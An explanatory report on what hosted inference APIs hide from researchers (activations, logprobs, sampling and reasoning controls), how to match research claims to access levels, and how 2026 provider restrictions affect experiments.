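# The limits of hosted inference APIs for research: control, internal states and cost

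## How a hosted model answers a request

A hosted inference API is a service that runs a language model on the provider's machines and returns the output to programs that send it requests. API stands for application programming interface, the set of rules by which one program calls another, and "inference" means running a trained model. The customer needs an account but no special hardware, and pays for both input and output text. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell their models this way. La Malfa, Petrov and colleagues (2023) observed in *Language-Models-as-a-Service* that such services return strings or tokens and don't let the customer inspect or modify the model's internal workings. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, cite recent surveys showing that research on commercial hosted models is still common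 and in many cases growing.

*PETALS* (Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2022) made the complaint that organizes most of this subject. The paper presented a system that spreads a large model over many people's computers, and argued that existing APIs were not an adequate substitute. Researchers could not change the model's control flow or reach its internal states, and might find that the prices ruled a project out. Although the paper was promoting an alternative, it claimed only that APIs were "often" too inflexible for research and that pricing shut out "some" projects. It cites another paper for the price complaint and does no calculation of its own.

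Researchers put up with these limits because large models need a lot of memory to run. Anyone could already download BLOOM-176B and OPT-175B, which have about 176 and 175 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training, also called weights). But running either one took over 350 GB of memory on accelerators, the specialized chips that do the arithmetic. At 2 bytes each, 176 billion parameters take up 352 GB, so the weights alone would fill four 80 GB data-center cards and part of a fifth. A laboratory could keep the weights in ordinary memory and load them layer by layer, but Borzunov and colleagues estimated that each token then took at least 5.5 seconds. With an API, the provider owned the hardware and did most of the engineering.

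### From text to the next token

A language model produces text by repeating one loop, and the complaints about control and internal states concern particular points in that loop. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) illustrates the loop with a toy customer-support agent. The agent's input is "refund order please", and it has only four possible next tokens: look up the order, escalate the case, ask for clarification, or deny the request.

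The provider's server first splits the text into tokens, which are often parts of words, and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. Meta's Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, and their tokens average 3.94 characters on a sample of English, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The user normally receives only a token count from this step, which the provider reports because the bill depends on it.

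Next the model looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for every token. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 has 80 layers, and each of its vectors has 8,192 entries. Every layer contains an attention block, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward block, which does further processing. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes both blocks as adding their results to a running vector for each position. In the toy example, one attention calculation at the last word puts 30.9% of its weight on "refund", 44.0% on "order" and 25.1% on "please", so the vector at "please" then contains some information about the whole request.

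A model's activations, or internal states, are the numbers it computes in its layers. They exist in the memory of the provider's accelerators while the request runs, and the server keeps some of them (the attention "keys" and "values" of earlier tokens) to avoid recomputing them for each new token. The API returns none of these numbers to the user. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) states that commercial APIs lack the transparency needed to study model internals, such as access to activations or to gradients, which measure how a result would shift if a number inside the network changed slightly.

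After the last layer, the model compares the vector at the final position with a learned vector for every token in the vocabulary. Each comparison yields a logit, the raw score of one possible next token. The toy model's final vector is (1.0, 0.5) and the learned vector for "look up the order" is (2.0, 1.0), so the logit is 2.0 × 1.0 + 1.0 × 0.5 = 2.5. The other three tokens score 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. A real model produces a logit for each of its roughly 100,000 tokens at every step, and the complete list stays on the server.

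Scores like these can be negative and need not add up to anything in particular. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, $K$ is the size of the vocabulary and $T$ is the temperature, a positive number that someone sets before the run. Dividing by a small $T$ stretches the differences between scores and so concentrates the probability on the leading token; a large $T$ flattens the distribution. Hydari and Iqbal calculate the effect for their four logits:

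| Next token | Logit | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 2.5 | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| Escalate the case | 1.35 | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| Ask for clarification | 1.0 | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| Deny the request | −1.0 | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

A logprob is the logarithm of such a probability. At a temperature of 1, it is about −0.45 for looking up the order and −3.95 for denying the request. Logprobs are usually the closest a commercial API comes to exposing the computation, and access to them has become more limited. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) reports that most commercial providers now return a logprob only for the token the model outputs. In *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI tells developers to remove temperature and logprob settings from any request that uses reasoning.

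The server now picks one token. Greedy decoding takes the most probable one. Sampling draws a pseudo-random number between 0 and 1 and picks the token whose probability range contains it. At $T = 1$ in the toy example, a draw below 0.637 leads to looking up the order, and a draw between 0.637 and 0.839 leads to escalating the case. Before sampling, many systems discard unlikely tokens by keeping either a fixed number of the most probable ones (top-k) or the smallest set whose probabilities add up to a chosen total (top-p). The server appends the chosen token to the text and repeats the loop until the model emits an end marker or the output reaches a length limit. The user receives the chosen tokens as text.

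Control flow, in the sense of the Petals complaint, is the order of computations that produces an output, including how tokens are picked and whether anything alters a layer's result along the way. With a hosted API, the provider's program runs the entire loop. Users can change the settings the provider exposes but cannot insert new code between two steps, which research on internals requires. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues give a small example of an intervention, a deliberate change to activations during a run. They prompt an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with "The truth is the" and set three numbers inside one layer to 10, which changes the model's next word from "truth" to something like "lie". Someone who holds the weights can do this in a few lines of code. No rewording of the prompt is equivalent, because a prompt changes the input to every layer at once and the researcher cannot tell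 which numbers changed.

### How much stays on the server

The size of the gap is easy to work out for a model with the dimensions of Llama 3 70B. Each of its 80 layers outputs a vector of 8,192 numbers per token, and each number usually takes 2 bytes:

80 × 8,192 × 2 bytes = 1,310,720 bytes, or about 1.3 MB per token.

That figure includes only one vector per layer and leaves out the attention weights and everything else a layer computes before its output. The user receives one token. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6 bits, or about two bytes. The layer outputs take up about 630,000 times as many bits as the token can convey.

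Published comparisons start from the same arithmetic. *Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (2026) calculates the capacity of text as the number of tokens times the base-2 logarithm of the vocabulary size. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) compares a token of about 15 bits with a single internal state of 2,560 numbers, or 40,960 bits, which is a ratio of about 2,700 to one. The ratio for the Llama-sized model is much larger because it counts all 80 layers, and each layer's state contains more than 2,560 numbers.

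These figures are capacities, so they overstate the information on both sides. Real activations do not take every combination of values that their bytes could store. A token also conveys less than its full 17 bits when the model strongly favors a few candidates. The toy distribution at $T = 1$, for example, averages about 1.4 bits per choice, whereas four equally likely tokens would give 2. The 630,000 therefore does not measure how much a researcher would learn from the activations, but it is large enough that nobody could expect to reconstruct them from the output.

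The pass through the layers involves no chance. Hydari and Iqbal note that it gives the same numbers every time if the weights, tokens and numerical conditions are the same. Someone who has the weights and a transcript can therefore feed the transcript back in and recompute the activations, apart from small numerical differences, long after the conversation ended. Someone who has only the transcript can't recompute them.

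Sampling also discards the exact probabilities that the server computed. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ different continuations of 20 tokens, by Hydari and Iqbal's count, and a request returns one of them. Repeating the request gives only a rough estimate of the probabilities, and the user pays for every repetition.

### What the provider puts around the model

A commercial service may do more than pass the user's text to the model and return the model's text. Michaelov and colleagues list parts that can surround a model, including system prompts (instructions that the provider places ahead of the user's text), filters, web search, customization to the user and hidden reasoning. They argue that an outsider then cannot tell whether a given behavior comes from the model or from these surrounding parts. They claim that hidden system prompts are nearly universal in chat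 products. The evidence for APIs is patchier, but providers document some additions. In October 2025 Anthropic stated that it automatically included a special system prompt whenever a request offered the model tools. For Claude Opus 4.1, this prompt was 346 tokens long in the default setting and 313 if the request required the model to use a tool. Even such short additions can matter, because language models react strongly to small differences in their prompts.

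Many current models generate working text, called reasoning tokens, before they answer. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for developers, says that the company does not expose this raw text, offers a summary on request, and bills the hidden tokens as output. In the guide's sample record, a response uses 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 are reasoning, so the customer pays for all 1,186 but can read only 162. The model generates the hidden tokens in the same loop as the visible ones, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. The user therefore does not know the full text on which the answer depends.

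Safety systems can also affect the answer. With the release of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced that monitoring would cover all tool-using requests from outside the company, and that OpenAI had trained the model so that it could be made to refuse more when a user is flagged as potentially high risk. Two accounts could then get different answers to the same question about computer security, for example, and a research group that studies dangerous requests has more reason than most to wonder whether its account has been flagged.

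When a model's weights are secret, even the loop is partly an assumption. In September 2026 the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka discussed a press report that GPT-6 Astra sends its vectors through the same layers more than once. He thought this highly likely, but OpenAI had not confirmed it and outsiders could not check. Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small model with public weights, is known to run its 22 layers twice, which makes 44 steps of computation and doubles the number of layer outputs per token.

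### Closed models, open weights and levels of access

A closed model is one whose weights the provider keeps private, so outsiders can use it only through the provider's service. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, tokenizer and architecture anyone can download and, with the right hardware, run. Michaelov and colleagues define both terms a little differently. Their "closed" system takes in text and returns only text, by a hidden procedure, and their "open-weight" model must come with enough code to output the full probability distribution for any input. A hosted model that returns some logprobs falls between their two definitions, but it is closed in the sense used here because the provider keeps the weights.

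It helps to describe a researcher's access separately from the model. Black-box access covers only inputs and outputs. Grey-box access adds some internals, such as logprobs for a few tokens, or the ability to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on chosen data. White-box access covers all the weights and activations, and lets researchers rewrite the loop that generates tokens.

Many researchers still call open-weight models through someone else's API, where they see about as little of the model's internals as they would with a closed model. They can later get white-box access by downloading the weights, or renting a machine that holds them, and running the same prompts again with access to the activations. With a closed model, any access beyond what the API offers requires the provider's consent.

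## Deciding what access a research question needs

A researcher can work out whether a hosted model is suitable for a study before sending it any requests. To do this, the researcher writes down the claim the study should support, lists what they would have to observe and change to support it, and compares that list with what the API offers.

The claim has to be more exact than research questions usually are at the start. "Is this model biased?" may be a question about a set of weights, an API on a given day, or the chat product that the public uses, and each calls for different evidence. Researchers also have to state how far the result is meant to generalize. Michaelov and colleagues begin their checklist for authors and reviewers by asking whether any main result depends on the model behaving in a similar way again. Authors who claim only that a system did something once can skip the rest.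 Supporting the claim "The model solved this problem on 3 March" requires a transcript and a way of checking the solution, while "The model can solve problems of this kind" requires a system that stays the same long enough for someone else to test it, and often access to more than its text output.

The researcher then lists the observations and manipulations the question requires. Observations are what the researcher must learn about the model, such as its answers, the probabilities of particular words, its activations or facts about its training. Manipulations are what the researcher must vary while holding the rest fixed, such as the prompt, the temperature, the weights or the activations. The wording of the claim is a good guide to what is needed. A claim that a model "answers" or "refuses" usually requires only the model's text output, while a claim that it "knows" something, or behaves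 as it does "because of" its training, requires more.

If the API lacks an item on the list, the researcher can narrow the claim, switch to a model that allows more access, or ask the provider for the item. The researcher may be tempted to substitute something the API does return without changing the claim.

### Five kinds of access

Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, sort access to language models into five categories and point to published studies that used each. Researchers can choose from these categories when listing the access their question needs.

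- Sampling means sending prompts by program and collecting the output. It can include seeing the logits or probabilities of tokens and choosing the sampling algorithm. Shlegeris and colleagues (2022) needed probabilities when they compared language models with people at predicting the next token.
- Fine-tuning can use chosen examples, a loss function of the researcher's own, or reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from a reward signal. Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel (2023) fine-tuned models on text that pairs answers with feedback on them.
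- Inspecting means reading parameters, activations, attention patterns or gradients. Burns and colleagues (2022) fitted a simple classifier to a model's activations to separate true statements from false ones without any labels.
- Modifying means changing those same internals, often while the model runs. Meng and colleagues (2023) did this to locate where a GPT model stores facts.
- Information about the model, which Bucknall and Trager call "meta", includes the training data, snapshots from different stages of training, sets of related models and details of the architecture. Olsson and colleagues (2022) used snapshots to study how models come to learn from examples in a prompt.

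A study can need to inspect a model's internals without modifying them, or the reverse. For example, a researcher can set part of a network to zero and observe the effect on the output without seeing the original values. The two kinds of access are worth listing separately because a provider might agree to only one.

Information is the easiest category to forget, because an experiment still runs without it. Bucknall and Trager give the example of *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a 2022 essay by a writer using the name janus. The essay reported odd behavior in a hosted OpenAI model and attributed it to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Several credible sources later told janus that the model had not been trained that way, which undermined the explanation but not the observations.

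Later taxonomies add to this one. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, treat time as a form of access, and note that two outside evaluators had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds a category called "outside-the-box" access, which covers information such as source code, documentation and logs. Papers also use the labels differently. Custom fine-tuning is white-box access for Charnock and colleagues, outside-the-box access in *Frontier AI Auditing*, and grey-box access in this report. A request for "grey-box access" is therefore ambiguous to the provider, and it is better to name the operations needed.

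### How access shaped safety research in 2023

Bucknall and Trager also tallied the kinds of access researchers had used. Between 3 and 7 April 2023 they collected the AI safety papers that Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Redwood Research and Conjecture had published since 2020, added papers that cited these, and filtered both groups by hand for relevance. This left 66 papers, 30 from the initial search and 36 from the citations.

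| Research area | Own organization's model | API only | Downloadable model | Mixture | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 11 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 19 |
| Evaluation | 5 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 15 |
| Interpretability | 14 | 0 | 9 | 2 | 25 |
| Robustness | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| All | 32 | 6 | 22 | 6 | 66 |

Only six papers relied on an API alone, and five of those were evaluations. The number is low partly because the search started from AI companies, where many researchers have a large model in-house. Industry researchers wrote 37 of the 66 papers. Of the 18 papers by academics, five used only an API, ten used a downloadable model, and one used a model that the researchers' own institution had built.

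None of the 25 interpretability papers relied on an API alone, which is unsurprising because no commercial API returned activations. Another possible reason, based on the interviews that accompany the count, is that several researchers thought interpretability methods were too immature for the largest models anyway. Most of the work used small ones. So the count alone does not prove that closed access was holding the field back in 2023.

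A count of published papers also misses the projects that nobody carried out. Bucknall and Trager interviewed 12 researchers, eight of them mainly affiliated with universities. Seven of those eight described access as a major factor in deciding which projects went ahead. One said that their laboratory had chosen other projects to avoid the limits. Another wanted to study how fine-tuning changes a model's behavior, which required being able to fine-tune one. Downloadable models did not help, because fine-tuning the largest of them was too expensive and complicated. However, the interviewees were a small group chosen for variety, and their experience is now more than three years old.

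Nobody appears to have repeated the count for safety papers. Broader surveys since then measure something slightly different, which is what models scientists use. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) searched 21 million articles and found 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026 that used language models for research. Of the 2026 papers that used a single family of models, 44.0% used an open-weight one. Among papers that used several families, which are more often studies of the models themselves, 87.2% included at least one open-weight family. The share of single-family papers that used OpenAI's GPT models fell from 80.9% in 2023 to 44.2% in 2026.

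An earlier, broader survey, *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), found that open models were even more common, making up 78% of the foundation models that scientists had adopted since 2019, although use of closed models grew much faster between 2020 and 2023. That figure mostly reflects AI other than language models, which made up 25% of all use, compared with 62% for vision models. Neither survey shows how deeply researchers examined the models' internals. A paper that uses Llama through a commercial API counts as open-weight research even if the researchers saw only its text output.

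### Matching the claim to the model

Michaelov and colleagues go from the claim to the kind of model that can support it. By evaluation they mean any test of what a model does, and by comparison the same test on two or more models. Behavioral interpretability tries to explain a model from its outputs, and mechanistic interpretability from its internal states. Their verdicts are as follows:

| Aim of the study | Is a closed model enough? | Is an open-weight model enough? |
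|---|---|---|
| Existence proof | Yes | Yes |
| Generating solutions that someone can check | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluation | Only in principle | Yes |
| Comparison | Only in principle | Yes |
| Behavioral interpretability | Only in principle | Yes |
| Mechanistic interpretability | No | Sometimes |

An existence proof shows that at least one system did a certain thing at least once. The validity of a checkable solution, such as a mathematical proof, does not depend on where it came from. Both kinds of evidence hold even if the provider later deletes the model.

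"Only in principle" means that a study would first have to overcome obstacles that the provider controls. Evaluation faces the versioning problem, because the model behind a name can change or disappear. Comparison also faces what Michaelov and colleagues call the credit-assignment problem, the difficulty of telling the model apart from what the provider puts around it. Behavioral interpretability is also limited by the shortage of information in text output. Michaelov and colleagues conclude that closed models are generally unsuitable for all three, and that reviewers may reject a paper that neither addresses these problems nor limits its conclusions accordingly.

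This standard is stricter than necessary for hosted APIs that return logprobs or let users pick a dated version. Whether a result is an evaluation or an existence proof also depends on how it is worded. "Version A scored 81% on these 500 questions in May" is a record of something that happened, and readers can use it that way. Claiming in the abstract that version A is good at law goes beyond that record.

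The table slightly overstates what open-weight models allow. It gives them an unqualified "yes" for behavioral interpretability, but the same paper's checklist requires anyone who attributes a behavior to a model's design to have enough information, including about the training data, to rule out other causes. Weights alone don't provide that information, and fewer releases now include it. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that models with disclosed training data fell from over 79% of open-model downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

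### The case for studying closed models

Michaelov and colleagues advise using an open-weight model whenever possible. For some questions, that isn't possible or wouldn't address what the researcher wants to know.

Some behaviors appear only in the strongest models, which may be closed. In seven of Bucknall and Trager's interviews, researchers brought up emergent abilities, which larger models have and smaller ones lack. One gave the example of variable binding, in which a user tells the model to let X stand for sunflowers and then refers to X. ChatGPT and GPT-4 did this easily, but the large downloadable models of the time struggled, and the researcher doubted that it was worth looking for a mechanism in models that could barely do the task. Those models are long out of date, but the same problem arises whenever a behavior first appears in a closed model.

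Michaelov and colleagues argue that reported performance alone is a poor reason to choose a closed model, because outsiders can't verify the comparisons behind it. This is a fair warning for researchers choosing a tool, but it applies less to those studying the model's behavior itself, since showing that a system can do something requires no comparison with other systems.

Research on a product or its users has to study the product itself. Hundreds of millions of people use these systems, and Michaelov and colleagues accept that research on how AI affects people should generally look at the systems people actually use. They say the same of research on harms, where even one documented pattern can matter immediately. An open-weight substitute would give cleaner data, but about a system that the affected people have not used.

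Behavioral evaluation often needs only sampling. One of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees thought that cheap and extensive sampling could answer important safety questions with "pretty good confidence". A transcript in which a model explains how to make a weapon is enough to show that it can, but testers who get no such transcript may have failed to find the right prompt. Charnock and colleagues give reducing such false negatives as a main argument for deeper access. A study can therefore show a danger with less access than it would need to rule one out.

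### Auditing a deployed assistant for bias

Suppose a researcher wants to test whether a chat assistant, as the public uses it, gives more stereotyped answers about some social groups than about others. The researcher has to vary the group mentioned in each question and collect many answers, each in a fresh session. This doesn't require probabilities or activations, so a commercial API seems sufficient.

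But the claim is about the chat assistant, which is a different system from the API. Between March and May 2026, Wang, Baumann and colleagues sent identical prompts within seconds of each other to the APIs and chat interfaces of seven ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini systems, with memory switched off (*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, 2026). Across nine benchmarks, accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. On 200 questions from BBQ, a standard test of social bias, GPT 5.4 Thinking beat GPT 5.3 Instant by 92.8% to 91.5% through the API but lost to it by 90.8% to 93.9% in the chat interface.

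Wang and colleagues did not remove the discrepancy by adjusting their API requests. Adding published versions of the chat products' system prompts reduced the average absolute gap only from 6.5 points to 6.4 for the five systems they could test this way, and changing temperature and top-p made no significant difference to accuracy. They could not confirm that the API and the chat product ran the same model, so part of the gap may come from different weights. Whatever the cause, the API is an unreliable stand-in for the chat product in an audit.

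The same mismatch affects other research on users. *Challenges of Auditing* (2026) observes that most evaluations of chatbots' health advice query the API, although the consumer product adds system instructions and memories of earlier chats. Researchers have a practical reason to use the API. Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 queries every three hours in the chat interfaces. At that pace, asking 200 questions five times each takes 20 hours. They also warn that providers' terms may restrict automated browsing. An auditor who can't test the consumer product should limit the claim to the API and say so in the title.

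### Testing grammatical knowledge

To test whether a model has learned a rule of English grammar, such as subject-verb agreement, researchers usually compare the probabilities it gives to two sentences that differ only in whether they follow the rule. The researcher chooses both sentences, so the test needs the probability of text that the model did not write, which most commercial APIs don't return.

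Hosted APIs let researchers ask a model whether a sentence is correct, but using its answer in place of sentence probabilities can reverse the result. Dentella and colleagues (2023) asked several models about 80 sentences and concluded that the models failed to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, paired each sentence with a matching one and compared their probabilities. The models scored at or near the maximum on every construction except center embedding, where people had also done worse than chance.

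The models davinci2 and davinci3 still performed near chance when Hu and colleagues asked them the question in the exact words shown to the human participants. With the same prompt, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 outperformed the humans. Asking a model about grammar therefore also tests its ability to understand and answer the question, and the more recent models were better at this. Researchers who compare closed and open-weight models this way could easily mistake a difference in that ability for a difference in grammatical knowledge.

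The retest would be hard to repeat on a current closed model. Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model since GPT-3 and Jurassic-1 that gives probabilities for tokens the user chooses. An open-weight model is therefore the natural choice, unless the researcher only wants to claim that the model answers questions about grammar correctly, which can be tested with its text output alone.

Probabilities can show that a model prefers grammatical sentences, but claiming that it represents grammaticality as such requires full access, so that researchers can examine its activations. This is because probability also reflects how common and plausible a sentence is. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) examined six open-weight models by training a linear classifier on the hidden states for ordinary sentences and scrambled copies. The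 classifier separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences better than probabilities did on English benchmarks. It was worse than probabilities at separating plausible sentences from implausible ones, as expected if it had picked up grammar.

### Finding the mechanism behind a refusal

The last claim is that a particular component inside a model causes it to refuse a dangerous request. To test this, the researcher has to record activations on requests that the model refuses and on similar ones that it answers. The researcher then has to suppress the suspected component during a run to see whether the refusal disappears, and add it on a harmless request to see whether a refusal appears. Changing an unrelated component by the same amount serves as a control.

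A commercial API offers none of these operations. A researcher can reword a request hundreds of times and record which versions the service refuses, but that record doesn't show what causes the refusals. A refusal may not even come from the model, since a separate filter could have stopped the request. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the field, makes the same distinction in its selection criteria, which exclude studies that only perturb the input to a black box.

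The researcher can keep the closed model and claim only that certain wordings trigger refusals, or switch to an open-weight model that refuses similar requests. A mechanism found in the open-weight model is shown only for that model, and its presence in the closed one remains a hypothesis. To explain how the mechanism arose in training, the researcher needs a model whose developer has released training data or snapshots as well as the weights.

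## Checking how far the API lets you control generation

Many experiments keep the question fixed and vary how the model generates its answer. A researcher may want to remove the randomness, write the first words of the answer, switch reasoning off, rewrite an earlier part of the conversation or make the model use a tool. During 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI withdrew several of these controls from their strongest models, so a method copied from an older paper may now fail with an error.

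The restrictions arrived model by model. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) give the dates:

| Date in 2026 | Model | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | Claude Opus 4.6 | Users can no longer begin the model's answer for it (prefill) |
| 16 April | Claude Opus 4.7 | The API rejects custom temperature, top-p and top-k values, and fixed reasoning budgets |
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 | Reasoning is always on |
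| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | Users can turn reasoning off only at "high" effort or below |
| 1 September | Claude Fable 5.1 | Users can no longer force a tool call; for new accounts, the API rejects some edited conversations |
| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5 | Reasoning is always on, forced tool calls return an error, and the API checks for edited conversations |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | The check on edited conversations applies to every account |

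OpenAI moved the same way when it released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), the model accepts no custom temperature or top-p, returns no logprobs and has no setting that turns reasoning off. Some of the company's cheaper models are more permissive, so the choice of model within one provider can decide whether an experiment is possible:

| Model | Can the user turn reasoning off? | Can the user set temperature and top-p? |
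|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Yes | No |
| Claude Opus 5 | Only at "high" effort or below | No |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | No | No |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No | No |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Yes | Only with reasoning off |

One model's rules don't carry over to its successor or to another company's models. A study on GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, or on Google's Gemini 4 needs its own check. The documentation may be incomplete. A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *New Responses reasoning.content, reasoning.mode, prompt_cache_options not documented by rejecting models*, reports that the API reference does not list which models reject which parameters. The surest check is to send a short test request for each setting before designing the study around it. The test should look for the expected effect as well as a successful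 reply, since a service could accept a setting and ignore it.

An error can also mislead, because it may come from the client library rather than the API. Since August, Anthropic's Python library has not defined the three sampling settings, so code that passes them fails before sending a request, even for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which still accepts them.

### Temperature, top-p and greedy decoding

Researchers often set the temperature to 0 to get greedy decoding, but this was never fully reproducible on a hosted model. Anthropic says that a temperature of 0 did not guarantee identical outputs on its earlier models. The setting did remove random sampling, however, so a single request could show roughly what the model's most likely answer was.

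Without it, the researcher has to repeat the request and count how often the model chooses each action. In the toy support agent described earlier, the model looks up the order with a probability of 0.637. A hundred repetitions would estimate this with a standard error of √(0.637 × 0.363 / 100), or about 5 percentage points. That is enough to see which action is most likely here, but distinguishing two nearly tied actions would take far more repetitions.

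Experiments that vary the temperature itself are harder to replace. For an answer of a single token, with no reasoning before it, the researcher could calculate the effect. If $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$ at a temperature of 1, its probability at temperature $T$ is

$$p_i^{(T)} = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

At $T = 0.5$ this means squaring each probability and rescaling the results to sum to 1. The toy agent's 0.637 becomes 0.869, which matches the figure computed directly with the softmax. The calculation fails for longer answers, because the temperature applies again at every token and repeated samples soon diverge into texts that each occur only once. It also fails when the model reasons first, because the temperature would also have changed the hidden reasoning, for which the researcher has no probabilities.

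Top-p matters most in studies of rare behavior. In May 2025 Anthropic lowered its default top-p from 0.999 to 0.99 for all models, to improve answers and reduce errors with tools. A top-p of 0.99 can discard the least likely tokens up to a combined probability of 1%. If an unusual behavior begins with one of those tokens, repeated sampling will never produce it. At the time of the change, users could set top-p back to 0.999, but on Opus 4.7 and later they have to use the provider's default.

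Anthropic recommends prompting to guide its newer models. Asking for "more varied answers" may well produce variety, but the instruction changes the scores the model computes for possible next tokens, whereas temperature rescales those scores afterwards. A researcher who finds more errors in the varied answers can't tell whether the errors come from sampling less likely tokens or from how the model interpreted the instruction.

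### Starting the model's answer

With prefill, the researcher writes the start of the model's answer and the model continues it. Researchers can use this to generate counterfactual continuations, which show how an answer would have continued if it had begun differently. For example, a researcher can start one arithmetic solution with "17 × 24 = 408" and another with "17 × 24 = 418", then count how often the model flags the mistake in the second. The two prefills differ by only one digit, so the comparison isolates that digit's effect.

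On Opus 4.7 and later, a request with prefill returns an error. OpenAI's older Completions endpoint served the same purpose by continuing the text it was given, but OpenAI's reference page for GPT-6 Astra lists that endpoint as unsupported.

The researcher can still put the mistaken line in the user's message and ask the model to continue from there, but this tests whether the model corrects a user. Models learn in training to treat user messages differently from their own, and a model that readily corrects a user's arithmetic may still build on its own errors. A model that always reasons first can also work out the correct product before it writes any visible text.

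Many people used prefill only to control the format, for example by opening the answer with a bracket so that the model would go straight to a choice. Structured outputs replace this use well. The user supplies a schema, a formal description of the permitted answer, and the service guarantees output that fits it. Both Anthropic and OpenAI offer this on their newest models. However, structured outputs do not let the researcher write the first half of an argument as if the model had produced it and have the model continue from there.

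### Beam search and other custom decoding

The criticism in Petals about control flow applies most directly to researchers who want to replace the rule for choosing tokens. Beam search, for example, keeps several partial answers and extends those with the highest total probability. Suppose the first token is A with a probability of 0.6 or B with 0.4, and the best second token has a probability of 0.5 after A and 0.9 after B. Greedy decoding picks A and produces a two-token answer with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. Beam search keeps both A and B and finds the more probable answer, which starts with B and has probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36.

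In principle, a researcher could run this procedure through an API, one token per request, if the API returned the probabilities of candidate tokens (logprobs) and let the user continue from any partial answer (prefill). The procedure needs both features, so it can't run on Opus 5.5, which lacks prefill, or GPT-6 Astra, which lacks logprobs. The same limits apply to any new decoding method that has to act between two tokens.

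The usual substitute for beam search is to sample several complete answers and keep the one that scores best on some test. This works well for tasks with a reliable check, such as code that must pass its tests. It is a poor replacement for beam search, though, because it can choose only among the answers it sampled, and it ranks them by the researcher's test instead of the model's probabilities. A study of decoding methods should therefore use an open-weight model.

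### Turning reasoning off or limiting it

To find out what reasoning contributes, a researcher would run the same model on the same questions with reasoning on and off. Nobody outside the companies can now do this with Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra. Claude Sonnet 5.5, released on 28 September, has a setting called "between_tools" that partly allows it. The setting turns off only the reasoning at the start of a response, and it works only at "high" effort or below. Anthropic's list of models now lets a program look up which reasoning settings each model accepts.

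Even when an API's switch for turning off reasoning works, using it may also change the format of the answers. Anthropic warns that Opus 5 with reasoning off can occasionally write a tool call as ordinary text or include internal tags in its answer. A scoring program that doesn't handle these would mark some answers wrong for their format and so overstate the benefit of reasoning.

Users of the strongest models can instead set the effort level, which runs from "low" to "max" on both Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. A researcher can plot accuracy at each level to see whether more reasoning helps. But the plot has no point for zero reasoning, because even the lowest level lets the model reason. If accuracy is 90% at "low" and 94% at "max", the researcher still can't tell how accurate the model would be without reasoning.

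The effort setting also changes several behaviors at once. Anthropic says that at low effort Opus 4.7 does only what the user asked, and that it uses tools substantially more at higher levels. A gain from "low" to "max" on a research task could therefore come from extra searches. Running the comparison without tools rules out that explanation but changes the task.

Effort labels do not mean the same amount of reasoning on different models. Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5* states that the default fell from "high" on Opus 5 to "medium" on Opus 5.5, and that the newer model tends to reason more at any given level. Running both models at their defaults therefore compares different effort levels, and setting both to "high" still doesn't make the amount of reasoning equal.

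Researchers also can't fix the amount of reasoning in newer Claude models. Earlier models let users set a reasoning budget in tokens, but Opus 4.7 and its successors reject this setting. The remaining hard limit covers reasoning and answer together, and the model receives no information about it. If the limit is low, the model reasons as usual until the server cuts it off, possibly before it has written any answer. Anthropic's "task budget", a test feature on some models, shows the model a running count of tokens, but it is only advisory and can't be smaller than 20,000 tokens.

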